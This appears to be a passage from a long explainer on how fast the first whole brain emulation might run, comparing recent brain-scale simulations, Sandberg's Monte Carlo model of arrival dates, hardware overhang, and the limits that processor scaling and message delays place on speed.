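A more complete model would probably run slower on the same machine. The Digital Brain's neurons average at most 1,000 incoming synapses, while Lu and colleagues note that real neurons can have 10,000. Its spikes also arrive without the delays of real nerve fibres. The accuracy test used steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than the benchmark's. After one second of model time, the voltages differed by about 5% from those in a much finer calculation, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues consider this accuracy acceptable for comparison with their brain scans, which they took every 0.8 seconds.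 Using 0.1-millisecond steps would mean computing ten times as many, though the slowdown might be less than tenfold because each step would contain fewer spikes.

The reported time also excludes input and output, though it covers the rest of the program, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the team's account of the same simulation for a supercomputing prize. Such exclusions can matter, since running time fell by 20% on average when Golosio and colleagues stopped recording spikes in their random network.

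Even the number of synapses may be too high. Multiplying the number of neurons in each region by their average number of inputs gives 23.9 trillion connections, half of the 47.8 trillion that Lu and colleagues report. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, Wang and Aimone (2024) accept the reported number as given. They estimate that the simulation has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and uses roughly a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine (one that performs 10^18 operations per second). They therefore think the largest existing supercomputers are nearly powerful enough to model every synapse. They expect models that include learning, random variation at each synapse and neurons with branches to need much more computing power.

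*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has since doubled the number of synapses. It ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its simulated connections do have delays, so a spike that isn't due for another 50 steps can travel between nodes while the processors do other work.

In the tests for which Feng and colleagues give times, the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. They don't say how much model time this covered, so nobody can calculate a speed-up. They also claim a new performance record for whole-brain simulation. However, the results they report are the model's size, the number of operations per second and how well the program uses extra nodes, and a simulation could set records on all three while running more slowly than the Digital Brain.

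CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 or so that its nodes could theoretically reach together. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.3 × 10^15 for the mouse cortex simulation, about 2% of the peak of the Fugaku nodes it used. Part of LineShine's peak may come from matrix circuits that are of little use for spiking neurons, but most of the gap is probably due to the time processors spend finding synapses in memory, which involves hardly any arithmetic. Dividing a machine's advertised peak by the operations a brain model needs could therefore overestimate the simulation's speed by a factor of 50 or 100.

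### A thousand times faster than life

The fastest machine in the table is BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University. Each of its neurons is a small analogue circuit whose voltage follows the equation for an integrate-and-fire neuron, so the chip doesn't need to calculate the voltage in steps. The circuit's response time depends on its capacitance divided by its conductance, and the designers chose values that make it respond about a thousand times faster than a living cell. All the circuits work at once, so adding neurons doesn't slow the others down.

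*Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024) used a prototype of this chip to steer a virtual bee. The bee flies at random for 50 seconds of model time while the network tracks the direction and distance to the bee's nest. The network then steers it home. An ordinary digital processor on the same chip simulates the bee's body and surroundings, and must also run at a thousand times real speed. A flight of 200 seconds in model time takes 0.2 seconds of wall-clock time.

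Schreiber and colleagues used the speed to improve the network by trial and error. They tested 320 generations of 15 bees each and adjusted the synapses between generations. The 4,800 flights would have taken more than 11 days at life speed. On the chip, they took 16 minutes at 1,000 times life speed, but the other steps between flights brought the total to about half an hour, so the project as a whole ran at a bit over 500 times life speed.

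The prototype has 32 neurons with 32 synapses each. A bee's internal compass uses eight or nine neurons to represent directions, but Schreiber and colleagues had room for only four. The title of their paper uses "emulation" to mean that a physical circuit behaves like a neuron, not that it copies a particular bee's brain.

The full-size chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the benchmark patch would need more than 2,000 of these chips. At 131,072 synapses per chip, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses (the lower of the usual estimates) would need about 1.3 billion chips. Neurons on different chips would also have to exchange spikes a thousand times faster than neurons in a brain do. The measured speed of the bee network doesn't show whether that is possible.

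A whole fruit fly brain is a more realistic target for existing machines. According to Tangermann, the wiring map researchers completed in 2024 contains 54.5 million synapses. Wang and Aimone cite work on the fly by Shiu and colleagues as an example of what such maps make possible, but they don't give a simulation speed. The benchmark patch has more than five times as many synapses, so judging only by size, hardware that runs the patch 20 times faster than real time should also be able to run a fly-sized network of point neurons faster than real time. But a real wiring map is less evenly connected than the benchmark, which makes it harder to divide the work equally between processors.

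### Why the human-scale models are not emulations

Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist* that even if researchers can build simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted in Tangermann's article on the Jülich project). Of the human-scale models, the Digital Brain has the best claim to represent a particular person, so it shows how much a brain-sized simulation differs from a simulation of a brain.

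The model's large-scale anatomy comes from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The scans divide his brain into 23,863 small blocks, each of which represents 3.6 million neurons on average. The amount of grey matter in a block determines how many neurons it has in the model. Another type of scan, which detects the direction of nerve fibres, provides an estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks connects. Only about 4 million pairs, or 0.72%, are connected.

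The program draws everything below that scale at random. About 4 million measurements of Feng's connections constrain 47.8 trillion synapses, or one measurement for every 12 million synapses. If Lu and colleagues drew the synapses again, they would get a different network that was an equally good model of Feng's brain. His childhood memories presumably depend on the details that were drawn at random, so the simulation would not reproduce them.

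Lu and colleagues compared the model with the brain of a member of their team. They tuned it so that its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched those in his MRI scans at rest, reaching an average correlation of 0.93. They then tried a task in which he rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. Because nobody knows how to convert a picture into suitable input for such a model, they adjusted the input to its visual region until that region reproduced the response in the scan, and let the activity spread from there. The average correlation across the brain in this task was 0.53. A statistical model used the simulated activity to predict his ratings in 30 trials, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings.

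This is more than chance, but it is weak evidence that the model works the way his brain does. The scanner measures blood flow, averaged over millions of neurons and most of a second, and many different circuits could produce the same average. Lu and colleagues say that the fit is of limited use for judging the model's value to neuroscience. They also compared a small test network inside the simulation with the same network on an ordinary processor. The spikes came at exactly the same times, which is good evidence that the program solves its equations correctly, but doesn't show that they are the right equations for a brain.

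CerebroSim also takes its large-scale anatomy from scans and draws the individual connections at random, so it can save memory by regenerating them, as Izhikevich's simulation did. Normally, when a neuron fires, the program looks up a stored list of the neurons it connects to and the strength of each connection. CerebroSim can instead feed the neuron's identification number and a few other values into a random-number generator, which produces the same list every time, so the list doesn't have to be stored. In a test on 144 nodes, with a little under 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The index alone reduced it to 65%.

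Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full simulation regenerated its synapses or stored them. It may have had enough memory to store them. The smallest set of nodes on which they could run the whole-brain model has about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues store a synapse in 7 bytes, although a whole-brain model would need more bytes for the address of the receiving neuron.

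An emulation could use the compact index, which works for any sparse network, but it would still have to store each scanned synapse and fetch it from memory whenever a spike arrived. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses. Its GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than 5 bytes per reported synapse. The simulation's speed may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the same GPUs could run a model with one person's connections, even if that model fitted into their memory.

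Regeneration also requires synapses that never change, and neither human-scale model can learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think too little is known about how synapses change to set the rules for a whole brain. The benchmark speeds are for fixed synapses too. Kurth and colleagues point out that NEST could let connections change because it stores every one, but their runs didn't use this feature. With learning switched on, a program has to read the old connection strengths, calculate new ones and write them back to memory. None of the speeds in the table for cortex or whole-brain models includes that extra work.

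## Would the first emulation run at human speed?

The first emulation will run on whatever computers its builders can get when the last missing piece of the technology is ready. Chace thinks it might well start at the speed of the brain it copies. The economist Robin Hanson also has the first emulations running "near the speed of ordinary humans" in *Variations*, a chapter of his book about a society of emulations. But the amount of computing that builders can buy and the amount that one mind needs depend on different things, and they could easily differ by a factor of a thousand or a million. Which is larger depends mostly on which piece of the technology is ready last.

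### The missing piece

Sandberg and Bostrom think that if scanning, modelling and computing develop independently, the three are unlikely to be ready for a human brain at the same time.

If computing comes last, the scan and the model will exist before any affordable machine can run them at human speed. The builders can still run the emulation on a slower machine. One with a hundredth of the necessary power gives a speed-up of 0.01, which is enough to answer a question if people are patient. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect early emulations to run slower than the brain in this case. The Fudan team likewise ran their human-scale simulation below human speed, at between about 1/65 and 1/120 of it, depending on how often the simulated neurons fired.

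Accepting a slow run could bring the first emulation forward by years. If chips' peak arithmetic speed keeps tripling every two years, a project willing to start at 1% of human speed could begin a little over eight years before one that waits for human speed with the same number of chips. If memory bandwidth sets the speed, the head start is almost 20 years, because bandwidth has grown more slowly. In either case, the emulation would take as long as the head start to reach human speed if its operators only replaced old chips with new ones.

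AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulation's speed cuts the computing power it needs by about half, but it still needs just as much memory to store its brain. Once memory accounts for most of the cost, slowing the emulation further saves little money. So even a very slow first run has to wait until builders can afford enough memory to store the whole brain.

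If scanning or modelling comes last, computers will keep improving in the meantime because people want them for other things. When somebody completes the model, there may be a machine with 1,000 times the power it needs. The operators could try to run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed, or 1,000 copies at human speed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect research in this case to move rapidly from simple animals to complex ones, on relatively small computers.

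Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the order also affects how much warning people get. People can watch emulations of larger and larger animals appear before the human one if computing is the limit, but there may be little to see if modelling is. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary and discussion of Bostrom's chapter, compares an abrupt arrival to picking a lock. If an advanced civilisation kept its technology locked up nearby, people could improve their lock-picking tools for years and get nothing, then get all the technology at once when the lock opened.

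However, the first working model might use up much of the spare computing, because it may include a lot of detail that later models can leave out. By the roadmap's estimates, that detail could multiply the computing needed by as much as ten million. Even a late breakthrough in modelling could therefore produce a very slow first emulation.

### Spare computing

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg worked out the consequences of spare computing power for AI in general. They were responding to researchers who predicted human-level AI by extrapolating the falling price of hardware. Sandberg outlines their argument in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

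By his account, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, with nothing like the same improvement in machine intelligence. That suggests that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which extra researchers don't speed up much. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do better than a thousand people working for ten. If insights are the limit, hardware passes the human level long before anyone knows how to use it. There is then spare hardware when the first human-level AI arrives, which Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang", and the AI's owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. If hardware is the limit, the first AI will use nearly everything its builders can afford, and further growth will require more hardware.

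Sandberg concludes that human-level AI will either come early and start gradually or come late and start abruptly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival. The history of AI since 2010 counts against his premise, since training on far more hardware greatly improved AI systems. But he notes that an overhang can also occur with emulations if neuroscience is the bottleneck, and that claim doesn't depend on what happened in AI.

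Spending money on scanning and neuroscience makes the first emulation more likely to run slowly, because the model would be finished before computers were much more powerful than it required. Sandberg suggests working harder on both for roughly this reason, as he thinks it would be dangerous for emulations to arrive abruptly and unpredictably.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order of arrival is. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for whatever is uncertain, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times to see how the outcomes spread. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one it drew:

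- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical behaviour of cells (around level 5 of the roadmap) and varying by about one level;
- the project's budget for computing, between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely;
- a future curve for computing power per dollar, fitted to historical data and levelling off eventually;
- a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning begins, and a time to complete it that averages about 10 years;
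- a time to work out how to turn scans into models, counted from the same starting year, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

Emulation arrives in the year when the last of these is ready:

arrival = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. It arrives before 2053 in a quarter of them and before 2040 in 2.4%. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

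These percentages depend heavily on the curve for computing power, as Sandberg shows by trying two alternatives.

| Hardware data and curve | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee data, levelling off | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Exponential growth without a limit | 2115 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Does not apply |

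The exponential curve gives later dates because it follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. It also leads to the kind of future that Sandberg had found hard to defend in 2010, in which emulation comes late, hardware is still the last ingredient, and there is little computing power to spare. Slow progress in hardware is enough to produce that future.

Sandberg measures spare computing by the number of human-speed emulations that a million dollars would buy on the day the first one becomes possible. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1. When scanning or neuroscience is last, it can be enormous. Half of his scenarios fall below 1,000, but the top quarter begins at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16. The extreme cases assume a surprisingly simple brain and a late breakthrough, and Sandberg is unsure how seriously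 to take them.

The model assumes that a hardware-limited emulation would start at human speed, so it can't be used as evidence for that. It sets the hardware date as the point when the budget can buy enough computing power to run exactly one emulation at human speed (a speed-up of 1). Sandberg says in a footnote that a project that accepted a slower emulation could succeed earlier, and that he hasn't modelled this. If the model included that option, hardware would less often be the last requirement met, and when it was, the first emulation would start below human speed.

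He also warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses about the inputs. The billion dollars he allowed the richest project already looks too low. Renting as many H100s as xAI's Colossus had in 2024 would cost about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour, a typical price. Larger budgets would reduce the share of futures in which hardware comes last.

### Reasons to choose human speed

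If the machine can run the emulation faster than human speed, its operators have to choose a speed. Human speed has some obvious attractions.

Conversation is one reason to run the first emulation at human speed. At a hundredth of that speed, an answer that takes five seconds to say would take more than eight minutes to arrive. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk on the economics of emulation, expects emulations that deal with humans to run at human speed. He also expects emulations to settle at the same speeds as those they socialise with, and the first one will have only humans for company. But the talk deliberately skips the transition and describes a settled society of emulations, so it is better evidence about which speeds are convenient than about how the first emulation will start. A fast emulation can also hold a conversation by slowing down when somebody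 speaks to it, or by pausing until they finish. Conversation therefore only requires a machine that can reach human speed when necessary, and written messages don't require even that.

A robot body is a stricter constraint. Hanson points out that our reaction time matches our size. We react in about a tenth of a second at best, and our limbs don't swing back and forth more than about ten times a second. If a human-sized robot trips, it hits the floor in about a second. An emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would experience that fall as lasting ten milliseconds, far too short to put out a hand. At 16 times human speed, a body of the usual size would feel very sluggish, and Hanson calculates that a comfortable one would have to be 16 times shorter, or about 11 centimetres tall. These limits don't apply to a virtual body that runs at the same speed as the emulation's brain, so builders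 who can't reach human speed would presumably start with one.

Comparing the emulation with the original person mostly doesn't require human speed. The likely scanning methods destroy the brain, so researchers would have to compare the emulation with recordings made before the scan. They could replay the same sights and sounds at any speed, as long as these stay in step with model time, and check whether the responses fall within the normal range. Sandberg and Bostrom don't expect an exact match, because noise and chaos make even a good copy drift from the original. Human speed would matter if the person's friends and family judged the emulation in live conversation, because they would notice odd pauses and a wrong tone of voice.

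The last reason is cost, and here human speed has no special status. If computing costs rise in proportion to speed and memory costs stay fixed,

cost of one subjective hour = (hourly cost of memory ÷ speed-up) + computing cost of one subjective hour.

If memory costs $10,000 per wall-clock hour and the computing for an hour of thought costs another $10,000, a subjective hour costs $20,000 at human speed. At a tenth of human speed it costs $110,000, because the operators pay for ten hours of memory to get one hour of thought. At ten times human speed it costs $11,000. Thought therefore gets cheaper as the emulation gets faster, until the cost of computing stops being proportional to speed. Hanson assumes that it stays roughly proportional up to ten million times human speed, which is convenient for economic analysis but very optimistic from an engineering standpoint.

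A project with a fixed hourly budget may be able to afford only the slow version, even though each hour of thought costs more at that speed.

### Reasons to run slower or faster

Engineers testing a new emulation would probably want to start slowly, because they would want a record of what the model was doing when something went wrong, and a complete record is huge. Saving one four-byte number for each of 86 billion neurons at every 0.1-millisecond step produces about 3.4 petabytes per second of model time. The machine would have to write all of that every second at human speed, but only 3.4 terabytes per second at a thousandth of human speed, which is demanding but far easier.

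Slow runs also give people time to step in. If the emulation is confused or in pain, and the staff take ten minutes to notice and stop the program, the emulation experiences six seconds of it at a speed-up of 0.01 and about a week at 1,000.

Some faults only appear after a long time. Most of what neuroscientists don't know about neurons concerns learning and other slow changes, so an emulation might talk sensibly for an hour but deteriorate over a month. The 2026 forum post on emulation and AI compares slightly wrong learning rules to long-term drug use, which leaves someone recognisable but with an altered personality. Testing whether an emulation stays sane for five subjective years takes five years at human speed, 18 days at 100 times human speed, and 500 years at a hundredth of human speed.

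Even the early adjustments could be slow. The spinal cord holds learned reflexes, and a scan of the brain alone would miss them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic model of the cord and letting the brain adapt to it. They guess that this could take subjective months, as rehabilitation after an injury does, and that the virtual body would be more or less paralysed during that time. At a hundredth of human speed, three months of rehabilitation would take 25 years of real time. They also cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental problems within a few days, so the operators couldn't leave the body out.

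If computing is the last ingredient, the builders could start the first human emulation but couldn't find out whether it was stable. They could partly get around this by testing emulated mice. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 1/1,200 as many as a person. If the computing required depends only on the number of neurons, a machine that runs a human emulation at a hundredth of normal speed could run a mouse at more than ten times normal speed. If the mouse stayed healthy for many simulated years, that would be some evidence that the learning rules were sound, but not much evidence about language or personality.

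If they had plenty of computing power, the operators would probably run the emulation slowly for the first seconds, at human speed for the first conversations, and as fast as possible for long-term tests. Whether they have that choice depends on when the scan and the model are ready.

### What is missing in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle to emulation is a lack of data. Hardware also limits mammal-sized models, they write, but the lack of measurements to fill in those models is a more fundamental limit.

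Scanning has improved a great deal. Researchers have mapped about ten complete nervous systems of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several adult fruit fly brains. They have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and are still correcting the maps. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged is about 0.00007% of the whole.

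The cost of mapping a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping every neuron in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing, but Schons thinks it could now take about five years and $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, and at that price, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion.

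He bases this on three advances. In expansion microscopy, researchers use a polymer to swell tissue to 20 times its size, so they can trace the connections with ordinary light microscopes. The research organisation E11 Bio has developed protein labels that light up each neuron in its own colour. And PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tracing per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take more than seven million hours, so the five-year estimate depends on extensive parallel work or further improvement.

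The forum post's estimate for a human brain is lower, at 16,000 microscopes running for a year and $1 billion to $2 billion of parts. The estimate leaves out labour and storage, and assumes that AI will trace and check the neurons at almost no cost. It also relies on pairing fast microscopes with a tissue preparation method that researchers have so far used only with slower ones. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, or around 20 exabytes with the best compression so far.

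Scanning looks like a problem that money could solve. Turning a scan into a working model is harder to achieve with money, because nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections. Recording the activity of every neuron in a mammal brain faces severe physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain extremely difficult. Recordings alone may not determine the right settings for a model, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers also have to switch particular neurons on and off and see what changes.

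Zanichelli and colleagues propose to get around this by learning the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that rules found in worms, fish and flies also hold in people.

The worm is the best evidence that modelling could be the last ingredient. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet 40 years later, models of the worm reproduce only particular behaviours. Computing power is clearly not the obstacle, because a single modern graphics card can simulate far larger nervous systems. Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Schons describes a 2024 model of all 140,000 neurons in its brain that took simulated sugar signals as input and matched activity in real flies reasonably well. But he also says no existing model combines a wiring diagram, realistic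 activity, the influence of hormones and other cells, and the rewiring that comes with experience.

Far more money goes into computers than into the technologies specific to brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom observed in 2008 that mass markets pay for progress in hardware, while emulation technologies have few researchers and weak commercial support. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. If both trends continue, computers will keep improving faster than emulation technologies.

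It may still not pull far enough ahead. In the table, the scan and the model are ready in 2044, which would be early by the standards of Sandberg's model, and the builders have as many chips as Colossus had in 2024. The speeds are those calculated earlier for Colossus without its matrix circuits, extended for 20 years at past growth rates.

| Computing needed at human speed | Speed-up in 2024 | Speed-up in 2044 if arithmetic sets the pace | Speed-up in 2044 if memory bandwidth sets the pace |
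|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues: 10^19 | 0.67 | 40,000 | 74 |
| Roadmap level 5: 10^22 | 0.00067 | 40 | 0.07 |
| Roadmap level 6: 10^25 | 0.00000067 | 0.04 | 0.00007 |

These extrapolations are rough. They ignore the delays in passing messages between chips, which would rule out the highest speeds, and the 2024 figures are optimistic because they assume that data always arrives on time. The growth rates could also fall. But even for one date and one size of machine, the starting speed could range from tens of thousands of times human speed to less than a ten-thousandth of it. None of the six projections is within a factor of ten of human speed.

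The first emulation could run near human speed by accident. The builders need enough chips to hold the model, and because chips come with a fixed ratio of memory to arithmetic, this also determines how much arithmetic they get. A 3-petabyte model fills 37,500 H100s. Not counting their matrix circuits, these chips perform about 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second. An event-driven program that needs between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second would run on them at 2.5 to 8 times human speed, if it used them perfectly. A program that updates every synapse at every step would need 1.4 × 10^19 and run at about 0.18 times human speed. The forum post uses the same reasoning, with some allowance for delays, and concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed.

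Chace's guess is therefore reasonable for a simple model on present-day chips, but it would be less reasonable for the same model on the chips of 2044. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory capacity, so the smallest machine that can hold a given model tends to become more powerful than is needed to run the model at human speed.

### If other AI comes first

The forum post predicts AI that can match people generally within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It gives emulation little chance of arriving first, since nobody has mapped even a mouse brain. This is consistent with the forecast of Schons, one of the more hopeful writers on emulation, who thinks people reading his essay now will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer, but over the next few decades rather than in the next few years.

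The main argument for emulation arriving first is that AI designed from scratch would take centuries at past rates of progress, while emulation needs only better versions of existing tools. Recent progress in AI makes the estimate of centuries hard to defend. More spending on emulation could change the order, since it gets a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. According to the forum post, hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation forward substantially, but nobody is likely to spend that much in time. Research on emulation might even help AI to arrive first. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a good model of the cortex's circuits and learning rules could be useful to AI developers long before anyone had copied a person.

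Advanced AI could greatly shorten the wait for scanning and modelling but not eliminate it, because some of the steps are physical and better planning can't skip them. Neurons grown for experiments take months to mature, preparing brain tissue takes weeks, and a careful team would test its methods on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. The forum post's estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and more than a year if it doesn't. Those figures are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist.

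By then, companies would already have built huge clusters to run their AI, so the builders of the first emulation could rent a machine that no neuroscience project could have paid to build. Computing would therefore be much less likely to be the last requirement to be met. The forum post relies on a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If one emulation needs 20,000 of them to run at human speed, 1% of that stock could run 50. AI might also work out which details of the brain a model can leave out, which would let the same chips run it faster.

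But the emulation would have to compete with AI for those chips. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, and by the forum post's estimate the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An emulation that thought no better than those models would be a very expensive way to get work done. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation to disappear once human-level AI exists.

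The remaining customers would be people who want an emulation of a particular person, or scientists who want to study a human brain. The scientists might pay for speed to watch years of learning in a few weeks. A family that wanted to talk to a relative who had died would have little use for an emulation that thought faster than they did.

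## How far could the speed be raised?

If signal speed were the only limit, an emulation could run more than a million times faster than a brain. On 2026 machines the limit is far lower, because processors must wait for each other's spikes, and adding more processors eventually makes the wait longer. Energy could also limit the speed.

### Signals and switches

Chace's two-million-fold gain comes from comparing signal speeds. Signals travel at about 200 million metres per second in a computer and about 100 metres per second in a fast nerve fibre. A signal therefore takes a millisecond to cover 10 centimetres of nerve, but half a nanosecond to cover the same distance in a circuit.

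Many fibres are slower than that. According to The Conversation, the thick, insulated fibres that link the spinal cord to the muscles carry signals at 70 to 120 metres per second, while thin, uninsulated pain fibres carry them at 0.5 to 2. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) also expects speed-ups of a million or more. In the chapter *Scales*, he takes nerve speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres per second and assumes that circuits carry signals at about half the speed of light, which makes circuits one million to 300 million times faster. The lower figure is the better guide to a whole mind, because an emulation has to deliver every spike on time, including those on the fastest fibres.

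These ratios hold only for a machine the size of a brain. Hanson points out that a smaller machine could be proportionally faster, and by the same rule a larger one must be slower. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross a machine 100 metres wide. If that signal replaces one that takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain, the emulation can run at most 2,000 times as fast as the brain.

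The circuits also need time to respond to a signal. Hanson notes in *Scales* that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program took 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. He thinks a parallel program can do a lot in that time, so he considers speed-ups of at least a million times feasible, provided energy and cooling are cheap enough for people to use the fastest circuits.

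Real chips are much slower than the fastest circuits. The Graphcore chips that hold the record for the cortical patch run at 1.85 billion clock ticks a second. Hanson's calculation allows 10,000 ticks for 20 milliseconds of model time, which would take these chips 5.4 microseconds, a speed-up of about 3,700. Even that assumes very efficient software. With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, 20 milliseconds of model time is 200 steps, which leaves 50 ticks for each step, and a single read from the memory beside a core takes six ticks. In the record run, Schöfmann and colleagues needed about 8,150 ticks per step, about 160 times as many as Hanson's calculation allows.

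The physical argument therefore gives an upper limit on speed for hardware designed solely for emulation. How close a supercomputer can get to that limit depends on how well its processors work together.

### Why extra processors stop helping

Operators who want more speed can spread an emulation over more processors. Each processor then has fewer neurons to update, so the computing in each step takes less time. But the processors still have to wait for each other at every step:

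time per step = (computing time on one processor ÷ number of processors) + waiting time.

Suppose an emulation takes 90 microseconds of computing and 10 of waiting to simulate 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, so it runs at human speed. Ten times as many processors would cut the total to 19 microseconds, a speed-up of 5.3, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 10.9, a speed-up of 9.2. Adding more processors can't raise the speed-up past 10, because the 10 microseconds of waiting remain. In practice the waiting time usually grows, since more processors have more messages to exchange.

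Strong scaling is the gain in speed from adding processors to a model of fixed size. An efficiency of 100% means that four times as many processors make the model run four times as fast. The table gives results for CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine, and for the cortical patch. The patch's efficiencies were calculated from its measured speeds.

| Model | Hardware | Increase in hardware | Efficiency | Increase in speed |
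|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim, quarter-brain | 576 to 9,216 nodes | 16× | 90% | 14.4× |
| CerebroSim, half-brain | 2,304 to 9,216 nodes | 4× | 93% | 3.7× |
| CerebroSim, half-brain | 2,304 to 18,432 nodes | 8× | 71% | 5.7× |
| CerebroSim, whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 nodes | 4× | 94% | 3.8× |
| Cortical patch | One to two 128-core computers | 2× | 63% | 1.3× |
| Cortical patch | Four to eight Graphcore chips | 2× | 34% | 0.69× |

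The whole-brain run came close to the ideal, although its actual speed is unknown. Feng and colleagues also report 91% efficiency when the model grows along with the machine. This kind of scaling is useful for simulating larger brains, but it doesn't make any brain run faster.

The gains began to fade in the half-brain run, where doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 raised the speed by only about 53%. Feng and colleagues explain that the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while their messages were in transit. But the quarter-brain run on 9,216 nodes had just as few neurons per node and still reached 90%. The larger number of nodes that had to communicate probably explains the difference. The equivalent test for the whole brain would need 36,864 nodes, and LineShine has only 22,680.

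The cortical patch reached its limit with far less hardware. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four Graphcore chips to eight, the speed-up fell from 22.7 to 15.6, because each step took 6.4 microseconds instead of 4.4. The extra communication added more time than the lighter workload saved. Even with four chips, each core had only about 13 neurons, compared with about 7,700 in the whole-brain run on LineShine, so there was little computing left to divide.

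Uneven work adds to the waiting. Each Graphcore core runs six threads, or separate streams of instructions. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the average thread in the record configuration handles 2.7 synapses per step, but the busiest handles about 18, and all the others wait for it. Spreading the most active neurons more evenly between cores helped somewhat but didn't remove these peaks, which depend partly on bursts of firing.

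Schöfmann and colleagues expect extra chips to help more with models that need more computing per neuron, or whose activity stays within small regions. A detailed emulation would have more work to divide among processors, so it could use more of them before it stopped getting faster, though it would also start from a much lower speed.

### How message delays cap the speed

Even with unlimited computing power, an emulation could run no faster than its messages allow:

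greatest speed-up = model time between exchanges ÷ wall-clock time per exchange.

Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make one hop through LineShine's network. If the processors must exchange spikes once per 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) of model time, the speed-up can't exceed 100 ÷ 1.07, or about 93. With one exchange per millisecond, the cap is about 930. Nobody has measured these caps, which are calculated from the hop time and leave no time for computing.

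Messages may also need more than one hop. In the whole-brain run, each of nearly 295,000 processes (running copies of the program, 16 to a node) sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message is 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach full capacity, so CerebroSim bundles messages going the same way and relays them through other processes. The best arrangement in tests was a three-dimensional virtual network, in which a message may need one hop along each dimension. Three hops in a row would lower the two caps to about 31 and 310.

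The signal delays in a real brain raise the cap on speed, because the processor simulating the receiving neuron doesn't need a spike until it is due to arrive. Two processors can therefore run independently for a stretch of simulated time equal to the shortest delay between their neurons. In the cortical benchmark the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, and the wiring within the patch is random, so putting closely linked neurons on the same processor wouldn't avoid the need for frequent communication.

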